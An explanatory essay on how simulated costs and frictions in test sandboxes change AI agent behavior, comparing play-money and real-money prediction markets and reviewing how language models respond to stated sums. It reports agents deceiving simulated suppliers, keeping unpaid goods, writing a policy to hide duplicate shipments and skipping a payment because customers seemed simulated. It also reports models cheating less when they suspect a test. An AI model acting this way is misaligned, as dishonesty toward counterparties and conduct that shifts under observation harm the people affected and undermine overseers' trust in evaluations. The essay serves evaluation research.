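# How simulated costs and frictions change the behavior of AI agents in evaluations

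## What a test environment leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search or an email account, and reading the results. Before release, developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that stands in for the systems, people and money an agent would deal with in use. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of such environments, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) write that developers use them because practice in the real world is expensive, it can hurt people or expose private data, and nobody can reset real conditions to see whether a failure repeats. They add that researchers have established ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less to check whether it resembles what it imitates.

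Test environments usually leave out friction, meaning anything that makes an action costly, slow, uncertain or hard to undo. An agent that overspends in a sandbox, for example, loses no real money. Whether its behavior there predicts its behavior with a real account is an empirical question. Economists have long studied a similar question by comparing markets that run on play money with markets that run on cash.

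### One shop, run twice

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated vending business, is a convenient example because the company also has agents run real machines. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them, and simulated suppliers reply, haggle and ship. The goods arrive in a storage room, and the agent calls a tool to move them into the machine. A program calculates sales from the price, weather, season and day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is based only on the final bank balance, and the system prompt includes this rule. On the September 2026 leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an average balance of about $15,500.

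In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 much the same job in its own office. The prompt again instructs the model to make a profit from wholesale stock and warns that it will go bankrupt if its balance falls below $0. But now a person has to stock the machine, and Andon Labs charges by the hour for the labor. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that seven such machines were by then in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies and had taken more than $14,000, with customers requesting items over Slack. If the model orders the wrong drink, a real crate arrives with an invoice, and its colleagues still don't have what they wanted. Agents can also lose real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where agents invent businesses and compete for profit in the real world, a venture called Same Day Funeral Programs had made two sales and lost $503.

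A sandbox lacks many of the frictions of a real office. The agent spends no real money, and the only fees are those the designers wrote into the program. A week's wait for a delivery passes as fast as the computer can simulate it. Services time out or return partial answers, and customers lose patience and leave, only if someone programmed them to. Nobody catches the agent lying to a supplier unless the simulation includes a way to detect it. Each run starts from a clean copy, so damage from one run doesn't carry over to the next.

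Andon Labs added several of these frictions to the second version: suppliers that overcharge or switch the goods, late deliveries, trusted suppliers that go out of business, and customers who demand refunds. It drew on its experience with real machines, which is probably the best method available, though it favors problems the company had already encountered.

### The payoff channel and the belief channel

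Leaving a friction out of a simulation can change which strategies are most profitable, whether or not the agent believes the environment is real. Suppose a wholesaler charges $25 per delivery. An agent that orders daily pays $175 a week, and an agent that orders weekly pays $25. If the simulation omits the charge, daily ordering costs nothing extra, so an agent that learns from its accounts will tend to drift toward it. An agent that has always ordered daily will continue to do so, but its score will rise by $175 a week, while the weekly orderer's will rise by $25.

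The same calculation applies to dishonesty. Suppose a business keeps goods worth *g* dollars without paying, the supplier finds out with probability *p*, and discovery costs the business *L* dollars. Keeping the goods is profitable on average when *g* > *pL*. With $200 of goods, a one-in-ten chance of discovery and a $5,000 loss, the business can expect to end up $300 worse off. If *p* is zero, it gains $200. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes roughly this kind of conduct. All three models deceived simulated suppliers; GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol also had the second-highest average balance, $14,428, behind GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear how much of that balance came from dishonesty, but the score includes no deduction for it.

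In the belief channel, the agent infers that the costs are not real and acts accordingly. This requires evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it or that its surroundings are a simulation. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, this recognition may show up in what the model writes or only in its internal activity. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, readouts of that internal activity tied test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. In the post, cheema criticizes Anthropic for publishing little or nothing on which way those choices went.

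An agent that recognizes a simulation may take its obligations less seriously, or it may become too cautious. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) quotes Claude Fable 5, which was running a simulated shop, as writing that it "could reasonably skip" a payment it owed because the customers were only part of the simulation. A later version, Claude Fable 5.2, became timid, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. The model recognized the benchmark and recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and complaints for exam questions, and it was partly right, since the designers had planted those problems. But it placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished 12th.

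A small experiment isolates the effect of a model's beliefs about its situation better than any shop run. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used an artificial environment that tempts models to cheat, and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment measures agent behavior. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment. But the payoffs were identical in both conditions, so the difference has to come from how the model interpreted its situation. A model may behave less carefully if it concludes that nobody can get hurt, and more carefully if it concludes that someone is grading its conduct.

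The two channels need different fixes. A designer can close the payoff channel by adding the missing fee or auditor, but this does little to change the behavior of an agent that treats the auditor as fake. Even a perfectly convincing sandbox still rewards theft if it has no auditor.

### What exists, what the agent sees, what the score counts

The $2 daily fee in *Vending-Bench 2* exists, is stated in the agent's prompt, and is deducted from the balance that Andon Labs scores. Many frictions meet only one or two of those conditions. The cost of running the model is real, and Andon Labs plots it beside the results, but it is never deducted from the shop's balance, so an agent can use millions of tokens deliberating over a price without any deduction from its score. Delivery times existed and mattered in the original benchmark, but *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reports runs that failed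 after the agent misread the delivery schedule.

In *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test of tool-using models, each tool's description states a price and response time, but nobody charges the price or waits out the delay. The test can therefore show whether a model interprets a stated price correctly, but not how it behaves after three weeks of paying.

A simulated friction changes the payoffs only if it affects the score, either directly or by changing what the agent can do next. For it to change the agent's reasoning, the agent must be able to see the friction or its effects, but a description may be enough, even if the environment never imposes the friction.

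### Observation, action, transition, reward

Robotics engineers call the general problem the sim-to-real gap, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, carry their vocabulary over to language-model agents. For an agent with policy π, its rule for choosing actions, they define the gap as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where ψₛ is a metric in simulation and ψᵣ is the same metric in reality. An agent that handles 80% of orders correctly in the sandbox and 55% in the shop has a gap of 25 points.

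Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four elements of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. These are observation (what the agent perceives), action (what it can do, and whether a command takes effect as intended), transition (how the world changes in response) and reward (what counts as success). The shop's frictions fall under these elements.

| Friction | Element | In the shop |
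|---|---|---|
| Spending real money | Reward | A bad order leaves the owner poorer |
| Fees | Reward; transition if they drain cash | Hourly labor eats the margin, then the budget for restocking |
| Delays | Action, transition or reward | An order takes effect late, a call times out, or the wait itself costs sales |
| Failed calls | Transition | The payment service returns an error |
| Human impatience | Transition and observation | A customer sends a curt message, then leaves |
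| Detection | Transition and reward | A supplier notices the unpaid invoice and closes the account |
| Lasting damage | Transition and reward | The lost supplier stays lost |

Liu and colleagues put timeouts and partial failures under transition. They put latency, financial cost and hidden fees under reward, and the lag between a command and its effect under action. They do not discuss impatience, detection or lasting damage, so the table extends their definitions to cover these. Delay appears under three of the four elements, which is a reason not to treat the elements as fully separate.

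Zhou's group, which shares two authors with Liu's, measured the elements separately by testing 21 models on 199 short tool-use tasks, disturbed in 22 ways. Typos and rewordings (observation) lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Decoy tools (action) mostly lowered it by 10 to 20 points, an error message on the first call (transition) by about 30, and misleading tool names and descriptions (reward) by about 40. Larger models were not consistently more robust. But apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, the models had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small for late 2026, and the tasks lasted a single turn, so the results are weak evidence about a frontier agent running a shop for a year.

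Changes to what an agent observes can cause serious errors, though they can look harmless when they mostly affect spelling and phrasing. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the instruction was in Chinese instead of English. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found that Claude models behaved well almost without exception in written scenarios but often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. In an experiment designed to provoke failures, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

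### Three ways for a test to predict deployment

Predictive validity is the degree to which test results forecast deployment. A test may predict rates, meaning that outcomes occur about as often in deployment as in the test, without predicting rankings, meaning that agents place in the same order in both, or direction, meaning that a new version that improves in the test also improves in deployment. Any of the three can hold without the others. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, checks rates and direction. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, by Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), defines predictive validity as a correlation between rankings.

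Here are some invented scores for four shop agents.

| Agent | Orders handled correctly, sandbox | Orders handled correctly, real shop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 55% |
| B | 82% | 48% |
| C | 74% | 36% |
| D | 65% | 20% |

The sandbox ranks the four agents in the right order, so an owner who has to pick one of them can rely on it. It would mislead an owner who needs a score of 60% to break even, because all four agents score above that in the sandbox but lose money in the shop. Suppose B's developer then releases an update that raises B's sandbox score to 86% but lowers its real score to 44%. The order is still A, B, C, D in both columns, even though the update made B worse in the shop and better in the sandbox. If the old and new versions of B are counted as separate agents, the rank correlation between sandbox and real scores is still 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement.

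In *GAUGE* (2026), a test with simulated users and an AI judge ranked 25 agents in nearly the same order as automatically verified task results did, with a correlation of 0.94. The test did not reproduce that order among strong agents with nearly equal scores, which are the agents a developer has to choose between before a release. Patel and colleagues discuss a 149-team contest in which public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for execution, though the execution figure is based on 13 teams and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both studies compare one test with another, so they can reveal an unstable ranking but cannot establish that a ranking will hold in deployment.

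Simulations can misestimate how often an agent succeeds or misbehaves. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which an agent's success rate moved by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with actual ChatGPT traffic. Among misbehaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time, and its forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of cheating, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns but occurred at 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors more to differences between the simulated and production environments than to changes in what users asked for.

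Omitting a friction that would affect every agent equally changes their rates but not their ranking. The omission can distort the ranking when it helps some agents more than others, as with the free deliveries that are worth $175 a week to one agent and $25 to another. Evaluation awareness can also distort the ranking if one model in the comparison recognizes the test and the others do not.

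## Play money and real money in human markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on uncertain events. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose it costs 60 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% sells, which pushes the price down. Observers read the price as a probability, so they take 60 cents to mean a 60% chance.

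Play-money markets work the same way, except that nobody can exchange the currency for cash. On Manifold, for example, people trade in mana, which they can give to charity but not withdraw (*Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, 2026). Many economists expected such markets to forecast worse than real-money ones, because traders who guess wrong lose no real money. Researchers have been testing this for more than twenty years. The results are relevant to AI agents because a play-money market is in effect a sandbox for people, with working rules and no financial loss.

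### Football, films and elections

Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, recalls betting the economist Justin Wolfers a bottle of wine over play money versus real money. Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, a play-money exchange, and Wolfers backed real money. They and two colleagues compared NewsFutures with TradeSports, a real-money betting exchange in Ireland, over 14 weeks of the 2003–2004 National Football League (NFL) season.

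*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared prices for 208 games on TradeSports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money, taking the last price before noon on game day. On TradeSports, the average price of the favorite implied a 65.1% chance of winning, and favorites won 65.9% of the time. On NewsFutures, the figures were 65.6% and 66.8%. The average error, meaning the probability a market gave to the team that lost, was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. After 14 weeks, the play-money prices ranked 11th and the real-money prices 12th.

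The two exchanges do not appear to have simply copied the bookmakers. Their prices differed by 3.4 points on average, and a trader who used either exchange's prices to bet on the other would have made a profit on paper, so each market held some information that the other lacked. The statistical test was sensitive enough to distinguish NewsFutures from the average of the contestants' forecasts, whose error was 0.443, so it would probably have detected a large advantage for real money. NewsFutures did offer some financial incentive, though, because its richest players could bid play money for prizes worth a few hundred dollars, but they could never lose their own cash.

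Football is an easy case, because newspapers and bookmakers discuss every game in detail. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) compared the same two exchanges on a wider range of events. According to Luckner's (2008) summary in *Predictive Power of Markets*, they again found no difference for team sports, but real money was slightly but statistically significantly more accurate for everything else, including tennis, golf, politics and the direction of the stock market. The real-money exchange also had much less trading, with a mean of 201 contracts against 7,600 on NewsFutures. Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that traders in both markets can look up betting odds for team sports. Where no such odds exist, informed traders go to the market where they can profit from what they know.

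*Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008) compared play-money and real-money forecasts of box office for 19 films released between 1998 and 2007, using prices from the night before each opening. Forecasts from the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange were off by 31% on average, and those from the real-money Iowa Electronic Markets by 41%. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

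The real-money incentives in the Iowa markets were weak, however. Only people with a university affiliation could take part, nobody could invest more than $500, and in nine of the 19 markets all the traders were business students whom the organizers had given $5 or $10. Gruca and colleagues point out that people who trade with someone else's money may take more risks. In the market on *Tears of the Sun*, traders put an 87% probability on the film earning more than $60 million in four weeks. It earned $41 million. Anyone who expected that result could have bought the correct contract for about 3 cents, but evidently too few such people were in the market to correct the price.

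A cleaner comparison uses a single platform. *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) analyzed 44,169 trading observations from iPredict, which offered both kinds of contract. Across all contracts, play money was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant. When the comparison was limited to contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate. The result probably reversed because the full sets of play-money and real-money contracts covered events of different difficulty. A market full of near-certain events scores well without any skill, which is a problem for almost every comparison between platforms.

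Comparisons of the current platforms usually rely on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports a score of 0.119 over 1,141 questions since 2014 for Hypermind, a play-money market that Servan-Schreiber runs. The real-money platforms Polymarket and Kalshi scored 0.165 and 0.199 on smaller samples. Reweighting to match Hypermind's mix of topics lowered their scores to 0.155 and 0.151. The questions and years still differ, and he concludes only that the three are in the same range.

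Play money looks somewhat worse when platforms are compared on the same questions. In *Calibration City*, the developer wasabipesto describes linking 931 markets across Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus. No platform did best on every topic, but Kalshi led overall by a few percent. Manifold scored low enough that one of the project's donors complained.

Who participates can matter more than whether they bet real money. firstsigma's *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* found that Manifold, a play-money market, beat the real-money markets Polymarket and PredictIt on the 2022 US midterm elections. But a second play-money market, run on Manifold's software for a separate tournament, did worst of all. On the eve of the election it gave the Republicans a 74% chance of winning the Senate, against 58% on the main site. firstsigma had moved the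 main site's price by betting heavily on the polls, which happened to be right. The races were so correlated that firstsigma treats the whole election as roughly a single data point.

More money does not clearly mean more accuracy either. Clinton and Huang (2025) examined over 2,500 markets on the 2024 US elections. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), they found that PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, predicted the outcome better than chance in 93% of its markets, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket. A Kalshi spokesman told DL News that their method "completely misunderstands prediction markets". In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) found the opposite order for the national presidential race, with Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.166 to 0.185 for the uncapped markets and 0.219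 for PredictIt. Clinton and Huang's percentages count thousands of contracts equally, while the Brier scores cover a single race that Trump won, so markets that gave him higher odds scored better.

The studies suggest that real money gives a modest advantage on events with few good public forecasts. I put the most weight on the iPredict result because it compares trading on the same platform and the same events, though the people trading for cash may have differed from those trading for fun.

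### Whose money sets the price

Crane and Strumpf also had data on individual Kalshi trades, and many traders' bets look much less accurate than the market's prices. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Harris and had the lowest returns of any group. Casual traders' bets tended to follow the politics of the area where they lived. But people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets had no relation to how their neighbors voted. Their money set the price, so the casual traders' bias hardly affected it. PredictIt's cap makes it harder for heavy traders to outweigh this bias. In 2016, registered Democrats on PredictIt put 36% of their shares on Trump, and registered Republicans put 58%.

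A market's price can therefore be accurate even if most people in it bet carelessly, so we can't infer from the NFL comparison whether people bet the same way with points as with dollars. Real money might have made casual traders much more careful without changing the price.

The correction also depends on having enough traders. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), a field experiment on Manifold, found that markets with fewer traders were easier to manipulate, although the site's forecasts were about as accurate as those of traditional platforms. Randomly placed trades moved Manifold's prices for weeks, according to *Crowds Believe in You* (2026).

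An AI agent that runs a shop alone has no heavy traders to correct its mistakes. Its score measures only its own behavior, so accurate prices in play-money markets are poor evidence that the agent would behave the same way with real money.

### Wealth, refills and patience

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues divide a market's functions into getting people to report their beliefs honestly, getting them to do research, and combining their opinions. Real money probably helps most with research. It may be worse than play money at combining opinions, because traders made rich by a salary or an inheritance can move the price even if they forecast poorly. In a play-money market, traders build their wealth by forecasting well.

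A small invented example shows how this works. Crane and Strumpf's model treats the price as the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by the money each commits:

p = Σ wᵢbᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a market's price is the average of its traders' probabilities, weighted by how much money each trader has. Ann has 100 units and thinks an event has an 80% chance. Ben has 900 units and thinks the chance is 40%. The price is (100 × 0.8 + 900 × 0.4) / 1,000, or 44%. If Ann is right, the price is 36 percentage points too low because Ben has most of the money.

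Suppose both now bet by the Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth of a bettor's funds. As firstsigma explains, the rule multiplies a bettor's funds by the bettor's probability for the actual outcome, divided by the market's probability for that outcome. If the event happens, Ann ends up with 100 × 0.80 / 0.44, or about 182 units, and Ben with about 818. If it doesn't, Ann has about 36 and Ben 964. Ann will win more often than not, and after about seven similar questions she would typically have as much as Ben, which would bring the price to 60%.

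This process slows down or stops if someone keeps adding money to Ben's account. In a real-money market, Ben may add money from his paycheck every month. Hypermind gives no refills, but NewsFutures gave a little play money to anyone whose balance fell too low. NewsFutures still matched TradeSports, so the elimination of bad forecasters cannot fully explain its accuracy.

Newcomers with fresh balances have much the same effect as refills. Gruca and colleagues found no improvement in the Hollywood Stock Exchange's forecasts for 568 films from 1999 to 2002. The average error was 37% in the first year, 30% in the second and 36% in the last. The exchange grew from 350,000 registered traders in 1999 to more than a million by May 2003, and Gruca and colleagues suspect that inexperienced arrivals kept diluting the influence of the good forecasters.

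Scarce play money also makes traders impatient. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022) gives the example of a Manifold market that gave a wrestler with no political experience a 9% chance of becoming president. Correcting the price to 2% would have tied up a new user's entire starting balance of 1,000 units for two and a half years to earn 35, so nobody did it. Such impatience may help explain why prices in *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* overstated the chance of "yes" by about 8 points early in a market's life but by only 1 point near the end, though the post does not establish the cause.

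### Three ways to pay a trader

Luckner ran a field experiment that varied only the reward for trading. He randomly divided 60 German students into three groups of 20, and each group traded separately on the last 20 matches of the 2006 soccer World Cup. Every match had three contracts, for a win by either team or a draw, so their prices should have added up to about 100. Students in every group earned an average of €50.

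| How Luckner paid the group | Trades | Highest-priced outcome occurred | Average sum of the three prices | Correlation of prices with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 each, regardless of results | 1,520 | 7 of 20 matches | 97.7 | Not significant |
| €500, €300 and €200 to the top three | 962 | 9 of 20 | 102.8 | 0.85 |
| In proportion to the final balance | 1,319 | 4 of 20 | 53.3 | 0.51 |

The students paid in proportion to their balance were in the position closest to that of a real-money trader, and Luckner had expected them to forecast best. Instead they refused to pay much for anything, which he attributes to risk aversion. Of the fifty students who had taken a lottery test beforehand, nearly three-quarters preferred safer options even at some cost. Students in the prize group had no reason to be cautious, because fourth place paid nothing.

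The experiment is small, with only one market of each kind per match, and the gap in correct favorites between the prize group and the proportional group is only nine matches to four. Thin trading also weakens the results, since the fixed-pay group made no trades on four matches. But unlucky match results can't easily explain the sum of 53.3, which shows that a stake in the outcome changed how people traded and, in this case, made the prices harder to read as probabilities.

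### Real and hypothetical payoffs in the laboratory

Vernon Smith's *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982) sets out four conditions under which a reward lets an experimenter control participants' behavior. Participants must always want more of the reward (nonsatiation), and the amount they get must depend on what they do (saliency). The reward must outweigh other influences on their choices, such as boredom or the effort of thinking (dominance). Each participant should also know only their own payoffs, so that envy and generosity don't interfere (privacy).

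Cash is a convenient way to meet these conditions, but a ranking can also meet them for people who care enough about winning. Luckner's fixed €50 payment failed the saliency condition even though it was cash, because students received it no matter how badly they traded.

The evidence on whether payment changes behavior is mixed. Smith and Walker (1993, summarized by Luckner) surveyed 31 studies and found that higher rewards brought people closer to the predictions of rational-choice theory and made their behavior less variable. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments and found that the most common result was no change in average performance, although the variance often fell. Pay helped mainly in tasks where trying harder produces better answers. In experiments by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), however, people offered a small payment did worse than people offered none.

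Hypothetical payoffs mislead most clearly about risk. Holt and Laury (2002) gave people ten choices between a safe lottery, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. The safe lottery has the higher average payoff at 40% ($1.76 against $1.60), but the risky one does at 50% (about $1.98 against $1.80). Someone who cares only about the average should therefore pick the safe lottery four times and then switch, but most people switched later.

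Holt and Laury then multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 and 90. People became sharply more cautious when the large prizes were real, but chose much as before when they were hypothetical. Critics pointed out that participants had faced the small prizes first, which could have affected their later choices, but Holt and Laury (2005) found the same pattern after removing that problem. People asked to imagine a large stake therefore underestimated how cautious they would be with a real one.

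This is consistent with the market results. Forecasting a football game mostly takes knowledge, which fans acquire without being paid. But deciding how much to risk depends on what a loss would cost, and play money removes most of that cost.

### What carries over to AI agents

A budget limits an agent whether or not the agent values money. If the simulated shop has $40 left, the agent cannot buy $200 of stock. An agent with a small balance also has the same reason as a Manifold trader to pass up a slow but safe profit, so the designer's choice of starting balance influences how patient the agent can be.

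Elimination carries over to AI agents only if their losses persist between runs. Ben loses influence because he brings a smaller balance to the next question, whereas a sandbox that resets between runs restores every agent's starting balance. Developers can still eliminate agents by discarding those with low scores, but which agents remain then depends on what the score rewards.

Scoring rules can reward honest forecasts without any money. The football contest awarded 100 − 400q² points, where q is the probability that a contestant gave to the losing team. If a contestant believes that a team has a 70% chance of winning, reporting 70% earns 64 points if the team wins and loses 96 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.7 × 64 − 0.3 × 96 = 16. Reporting 90% instead earns 96 points or loses 224, which lowers the expected score to zero. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that pursues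 points.

A badly chosen contest rule can also encourage agents to take risks that would be bad for a real business. Suppose a contest rewards only first place, and every other agent finishes with $10,000. A strategy with a 10% chance of $50,000 and a 90% chance of nothing earns half as much on average, but it wins one contest in ten. An agent that is already behind therefore has good reason to try it. If the agent ran a real shop, the owner would have to cover the losses from the other nine attempts.

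Holt and Laury's participants were cautious because they could go home with less money. A language model has no money of its own to lose, so connecting its shop to a real bank account puts only the owner's money at risk. The model might still become more careful if it learns that the money is real, because it was trained on the writing of people who hate losing money, but we can't predict how much more careful from the human experiments.

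## How language models respond to stated sums of money

When a test gives a language model $500, the model receives only text, and it usually cannot check that an account exists. The text can still affect its behavior through associations learned in training, since people tend to write more cautiously about $10 million than about $10. A sum can also matter because of the objective in the prompt. If the prompt asks for the highest possible final balance, $9 is better than $8. In other cases the sum may have no effect, such as when a prompt promises a tip for an answer the model would have got right anyway.

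Researchers can multiply every amount in a test by the same number to partly separate the effects of a model's associations with particular sums from the effects of its pursuing the stated objective. The best strategy stays the same, so a model that only pursues that objective should behave as before.

### One game at ten scales

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran this test on the prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of a model play suspects under interrogation for ten rounds. In each round, both choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect, and the prompt instructs them to keep their own total penalty low. These are the penalties for one player:

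| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 10 |
| Defect | 0 | 6 |

Each player gets a lower penalty by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate (2 each) than if they both defect (6 each). Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by a factor λ, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. The penalties are 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1 at the smallest scale and 0, 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 at the largest. In standard decision theory, multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents, so an agent that cares only about the penalties should play the same way at every scale.

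None of the five models did. Over 10,000 games in five languages, their rates of cooperation varied with the scale as follows:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Pattern as the numbers grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | Rose steeply |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | Rose, then leveled off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | Stayed high throughout |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | Fell slightly |
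| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | Dipped, then recovered |

A change of units moved Grok's cooperation rate by 63.6 percentage points. Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at its lowest rate and the most cooperative at its highest, so a developer who tested at one scale could have ranked it first or last. The average rate across all five models moved by only 15 percentage points, because some models became more cooperative at scales where others became less so.

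The scale of the penalties also changed how the models responded to instructions. Each prompt included the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini switched to cooperating more when told they were cooperative, as expected, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish.

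Han and colleagues write that larger stakes usually have modest effects on people, that these effects tend to run in the same direction for a given game, and that they appear when the sums are large relative to income. Grok's response to stakes was much larger than people's, and the models' responses ran in different directions. Much of the change came at or below λ = 1, where no person would notice a difference in stakes. These differences make it unlikely that the models simply copied a human response, though they may have learned a distorted version of one. Han and colleagues suggest other possible causes: the story and the persona line stay the same while the numbers change, models process fractions differently from whole numbers, and companies train their models differently. Number formatting alone probably doesn't explain the result, because in a small check on Gemini, an extra decimal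 place moved cooperation by about 1 point, while raising λ from 0.1 to 1 moved it by about 10.

Most of these models are small, cheap versions, and the payoffs were penalties with no stated currency. The experiment is strong evidence that scale can matter, but weak evidence of how a frontier agent responds to dollar amounts.

### Endowments, names and currencies

In a public goods game, each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a shared pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) had three GPT-4o mini agents play one round with a multiplier of 1.6. Each dollar contributed returned about 53 cents to each of the three agents, so the contributor lost about 47 cents per dollar, whatever the size of the endowment.

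The agents contributed about 39% of their money when everyone had $20, 48% when everyone had $50 and 63% when everyone had $80. Each figure comes from only five games, and the researchers tested the difference between equal and unequal endowments but not the differences among the three sums. When one agent had $20, another $50 and the third $80, the richest contributed only about 44%, so an agent's response to $80 seems to depend on how much the others have.

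The game's name affected contributions about as much as changing the stated sum from $20 to $80. In four-player games, agents contributed more than 60% of their money on average when the prompt called the game the "Teamwork Game" and less than 40% when it called it the "Taxation Game".

The name of a currency, even an invented one, can also affect a model's choices. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models learned that people had chosen, for example, 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. GPT-4o inferred every time that the people preferred Tenits, though they may have wanted the larger number. The models then favored the currency that people had chosen, but less so as choosing it became more expensive.

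Researchers can sometimes observe these associations inside a model. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts. Telling Google's Gemma 2 to be more risk-averse also changed many unrelated concepts. When the instruction was strong enough, the model chose the less valuable of two equally risky projects, which risk aversion cannot justify. Directly increasing the model's internal "risk aversion" feature did not cause this mistake. A sentence about money may likewise affect more than how a model treats money.

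### Bets from $10 to $10 million

When choosing between risky options, models that reason at length before answering often just calculate which option has the higher average payoff. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models such choices and compared their answers with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher average payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models and below 0.5 for conversational models, which answer more directly. The conversational models' choices also changed with the order of the options and with whether the prompt described gains or losses. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference.

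A model that calculates well can still become more cautious when the sums are large. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a gamble with equal chances of paying half its average payoff or one and a half times that average, such as $5 or $15 for an average of $10. They then estimated the certain sum that each model considered just as good. When the average was $10, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued the gamble at about $9.50, or 5% below the average. When it was $10 million, they valued the gamble at about $8.5 million, or 15% below. Claude Sonnet 5's discount rose from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from zero to about 8%. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the average throughout.

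All four frontier models became more cautious with larger sums, as people do when large payoffs are real, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the models did not all move in the same direction. The caution isn't necessarily a mistake, because an owner may be much more worried about missing out on $5 million than on $5. But it limits what a small trial can predict. In a separate test with bets of 20 tokens, rewording the prompt had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, which consistently chose the option with the higher average payoff. That result alone would not have predicted its caution at $10 million.

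### Tips, threats and praise

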